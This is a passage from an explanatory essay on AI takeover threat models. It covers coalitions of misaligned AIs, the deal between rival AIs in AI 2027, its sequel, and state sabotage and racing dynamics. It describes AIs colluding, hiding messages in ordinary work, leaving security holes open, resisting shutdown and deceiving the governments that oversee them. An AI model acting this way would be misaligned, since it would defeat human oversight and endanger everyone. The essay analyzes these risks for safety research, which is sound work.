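Karnofsky replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to work together. "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans," he writes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The coalition could include AIs that people were counting on for protection. For example, an AI assigned to find security holes could leave some open for the others.

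In a passage that Harms quotes in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs, "all waiting against a calculated day" on which an attack would succeed. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge. Harms believes Yudkowsky's default guess is that the first AI to take off would seize everything, but sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off at about the same time.

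If AIs can form a coalition, they need an advantage over humans but not over one another, so self-improvement no longer has to put one project ahead of its rivals. The coalition still needs some source of ability and speed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe superhuman AIs, while Karnofsky describes AIs that may be no more capable than skilled people and rely on being numerous.

Neither argument shows that AIs would cooperate. Karnofsky only briefly describes how they might, for example by opening email accounts and writing to one another.

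### What AIs would need in order to cooperate

A coalition of misaligned AIs would need four things:

- **Shared interests:** each AI expects to do better by joining the others than by siding with people.
- **Communication:** the AIs can make plans without people finding out.
- **Credible promises:** each AI has good reason to think that its partners won't betray it.
- **A division of the gains:** every member prefers its share to a fight over the whole.

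People could try to make betrayal more attractive. In an example with invented numbers, two AIs have a 60% chance of taking over together, and each would then get half of what it wants. If both are sure to keep their word, the plot gives each an expected 30% of what it wants. An AI offered 20% for exposing the plot should join it only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its partner will share the gains. If people offer only 5%, a one-sixth chance is enough. The offer also has to be credible, which would be hard for a government that retrains every misaligned AI it finds.

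*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that people probably couldn't win such a bidding contest. In its analogy, a member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonizing nations against each other. The nations hate each other, but they understand each other's hints and talk to each other far more often than to the tribe. Both soon see through the scheme, use the tribe's offers as bargaining chips, and eventually make a deal better for both than anything the tribe could propose. The essay predicts that superhuman AIs would have a similar advantage because they could negotiate with one another much faster and more precisely than with people.

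A commenter on the essay replies that AIs partly aligned with human values would naturally form a coalition with humanity, as the Allies united around democracy in the Second World War. The commenter adds that misaligned AIs might form an opposing coalition, but probably wouldn't stay united if they won. The essay assumes that nobody has solved alignment, whereas the commenter expects some developers to have partly succeeded, so the two could disagree about which side would be stronger even if they agreed about how AIs bargain.

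Human institutions benefit from the difficulty of conspiring. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) observes that the US constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. The essay also gives cats as an example of a weaker party that does well, since they get humans to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. But cats have no say in what humans do with the world. People in a similar position might be comfortable, but they would have lost control.

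AIs might communicate by hiding messages in ordinary work, for example through slightly odd phrasing or programming habits. The essay on alliances suggests that they might not need messages, because very good reasoners would think alike and could predict each other's actions. This second idea is more speculative. Two AIs could reason equally well and still want different things, and an AI that could predict its partner accurately might foresee a betrayal.

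Copies of one model would find it easier to cooperate, and would have little to bargain over if they all wanted the same outcome. Models from different developers would have to find a way to communicate across companies and would know less about each other's intentions. Even if they all wanted to avoid shutdown, they would still have to agree on who gets what afterwards. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, might make models from different developers more alike.

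Even copies of the same AI can have trouble coordinating if people cut them off from one another. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a company blocks the shared memory through which half a million copies of its AI communicate. Researchers then question isolated copies about work that the AI has been hiding. The copies all give the excuse that the work is too complicated for humans, but they contradict one another when asked about details. This is fiction, but it illustrates how people might use interrogation to expose a conspiracy.

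### The deal in AI 2027

In the other ending, a misaligned American AI makes a deal with its Chinese rival. In September 2027, the fictional American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese competitor, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that its newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, OpenBrain's lead has grown to three months.

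In 2028, DeepCent's AI recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in the same position. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own government that the other country is developing terrifying weapons, so both countries give AIs more control over their armed forces and let them build robot factories with little regulation.

The AIs then propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace them with a new AI, Consensus-1. It supposedly serves everyone, but it actually serves the two AIs that designed it together. By then Agent-5 is far more capable than any human, but it still prefers compromise to war with a weaker rival. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in mid-2030.

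The joint successor, Consensus-1, is meant to make the AIs' promises credible. Once it controls their resources, neither AI can go back on the deal. The switch is risky, so they make it gradually. If one side cheats when 30% of its computers are running Consensus-1, it will have to fight those computers as well as its rival. Cheating therefore becomes riskier for the cheater as the switch proceeds, but this gives little protection at the start, when hardly any computers have changed over.

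*AI 2027 Response* doubts that the AIs could build such a successor. A model's values are bound up with the rest of its network, so copying them into a new system might take too much computation even if somebody knew how to do it. The AIs might instead fight, or agree to let chance decide which of them survives. But an AI that lost the draw would have a strong reason to break the agreement, so the AIs would still need a way to enforce it.

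Much of this story depends on self-improvement. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each working at 60 times human speed, and its research produces Agent-5. The deal also depends on that research, because the AIs can't write their goals into Consensus-1 until they know how to align a superintelligence. *AI 2027* acknowledges that nobody can do this today.

The race explains why people let the takeover happen. DeepCent's progress is a main argument against shutting down Agent-4, and American generals take humans out of military decisions because they fear China. According to the scenario's notes, the story would still make sense without superhuman persuasion, even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

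Even without self-improvement, rivalry might lead both countries to put human-level AIs in charge of their weapons, but those AIs would have no obvious way to guarantee a deal. OpenBrain would have had much less reason to keep using Agent-4 if there had been no race, and Agent-5 might never have existed.

### When one of the AIs is on our side

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a sequel in which two American companies are only one month behind OpenBrain. In this version, Agent-4 resists being shut down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then joins forces with DeepCent's AI. Neither can defeat the United States alone, so each has a reason to stay loyal to the other. Agent-4 also spreads to other countries and gains control of many of their weapons, but the two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%.

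One obstacle is Elara-3, an aligned AI that belongs to a rival American company and has far more computing power. The three AIs eventually negotiate a deal. Humans keep the Earth, a quarter of space and control of their own future, while the misaligned AIs share the other three-quarters of space.

Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will build an aligned AI, but also that at least one will fail to. Suppose each has a 30% chance of success and their results are independent. Going from one developer to four raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 30% to 76%, and the chance that at least one fails from 70% to 99%. Developers use similar methods, so they might well succeed or fail together, in which case adding more of them would change these chances less.

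One aligned AI might not be enough to prevent a takeover. It would have human support and wouldn't have to lie about its goals. But AI Futures Project notes that it might have to wait for human permission, while a misaligned AI could break laws and use weapons that are hard to defend against. Kokotajlo comments that the scenario seems a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar events often occur in the group's role-playing exercises. The scenario also assumes that the treaty holds, partly because that outcome was easier to model.

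### Sabotage and racing between states

Governments might intervene long before AIs could form a coalition. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no major power would let a rival get close to a monopoly on superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it controlled its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first by secretly tampering with its training runs, then with open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and as a last resort by bombing them. Burying a data center to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long.

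Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists and that recognizing it could lead governments to delay superintelligence and accept inspections.

The threat works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project and act in time. If self-improvement took a few weeks, a project might finish before its rivals agreed on what was happening. Sabotaging a new training run also does little to stop AIs that already operate companies and armies. Governments might also depend on AIs to watch their rivals. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so an AI like it could mislead the people who decide whether to attack.

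Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing is self-defeating even on its supporters' assumptions. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But then a rival has good reason to attack before the leader finishes. The leader could avoid this danger only in three ways:

- Its rivals don't realize what is at stake, in which case there is no race to win.
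- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely given the amount of electricity, equipment and staff it would need.
- Its rivals think they might win, which means that the race is too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

They also argue that an advantage could be decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly, because rivals would otherwise catch up or intervene. But such rapid improvement, perhaps through self-improvement, would leave the least time to develop ways to control the AI.

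Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9 points, that chance would have to be more than 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the state should race whatever its rival did. The case for cooperation therefore depends on governments believing that even the winner of a race would gain little.

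Governments may not believe this. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about its own survival would go ahead, despite a 10% risk of human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that competition could lead officials to accept a risk above 10%. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

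Sabotage could increase this pressure. In the ending of *AI 2027* where OpenBrain slows down, American cyberattacks and DeepCent's precautions against them reduce DeepCent's speed by about 25%. Its leaders suspect that their AI is misaligned but can't risk falling further behind, so they choose a quick safety method and hope it works. Threats of sabotage are more likely to prevent a takeover if they lead to inspections that both sides trust, but they could make one more likely if they lead to secret projects and rushed safety work.

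### One AI, a coalition, or a gradual loss of control

A single AI would have to overcome both people and rival AIs to take over. It could do so within months if it had a large enough lead or caught the others by surprise. A coalition of AIs would not have to defeat every other AI, but its members would first have to find one another and agree on terms. The coalition could seize power in only days, even if its members had spent years gaining access to weapons and infrastructure.

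People could also lose control gradually, without any AI planning it, as companies and armies hand more decisions to AIs to keep up with their competitors. A balance of power wouldn't prevent this, because competition drives it. This would not be a fast takeover, but it could leave AIs with enough control to seize power quickly later.

In *AI 2027*, people lose control quickly, but open violence comes much later. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and December is probably the last month when people could plausibly keep control. The mass killing comes about two and a half years later, because the AIs prioritize certainty over speed. If we date a takeover to the point when people can no longer reverse it, this one is fast. But people have probably lost control before Agent-5 makes its deal with DeepCent's AI, so the coalition doesn't explain the speed. The deal lets the two AIs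 avoid fighting each other afterwards.

A coalition of human-level AIs could still carry out something like the weekend lockout described earlier. If the AIs came from several developers, they would have to reach an agreement without people noticing, and a single model that expected a better deal from humans could reveal the plan.
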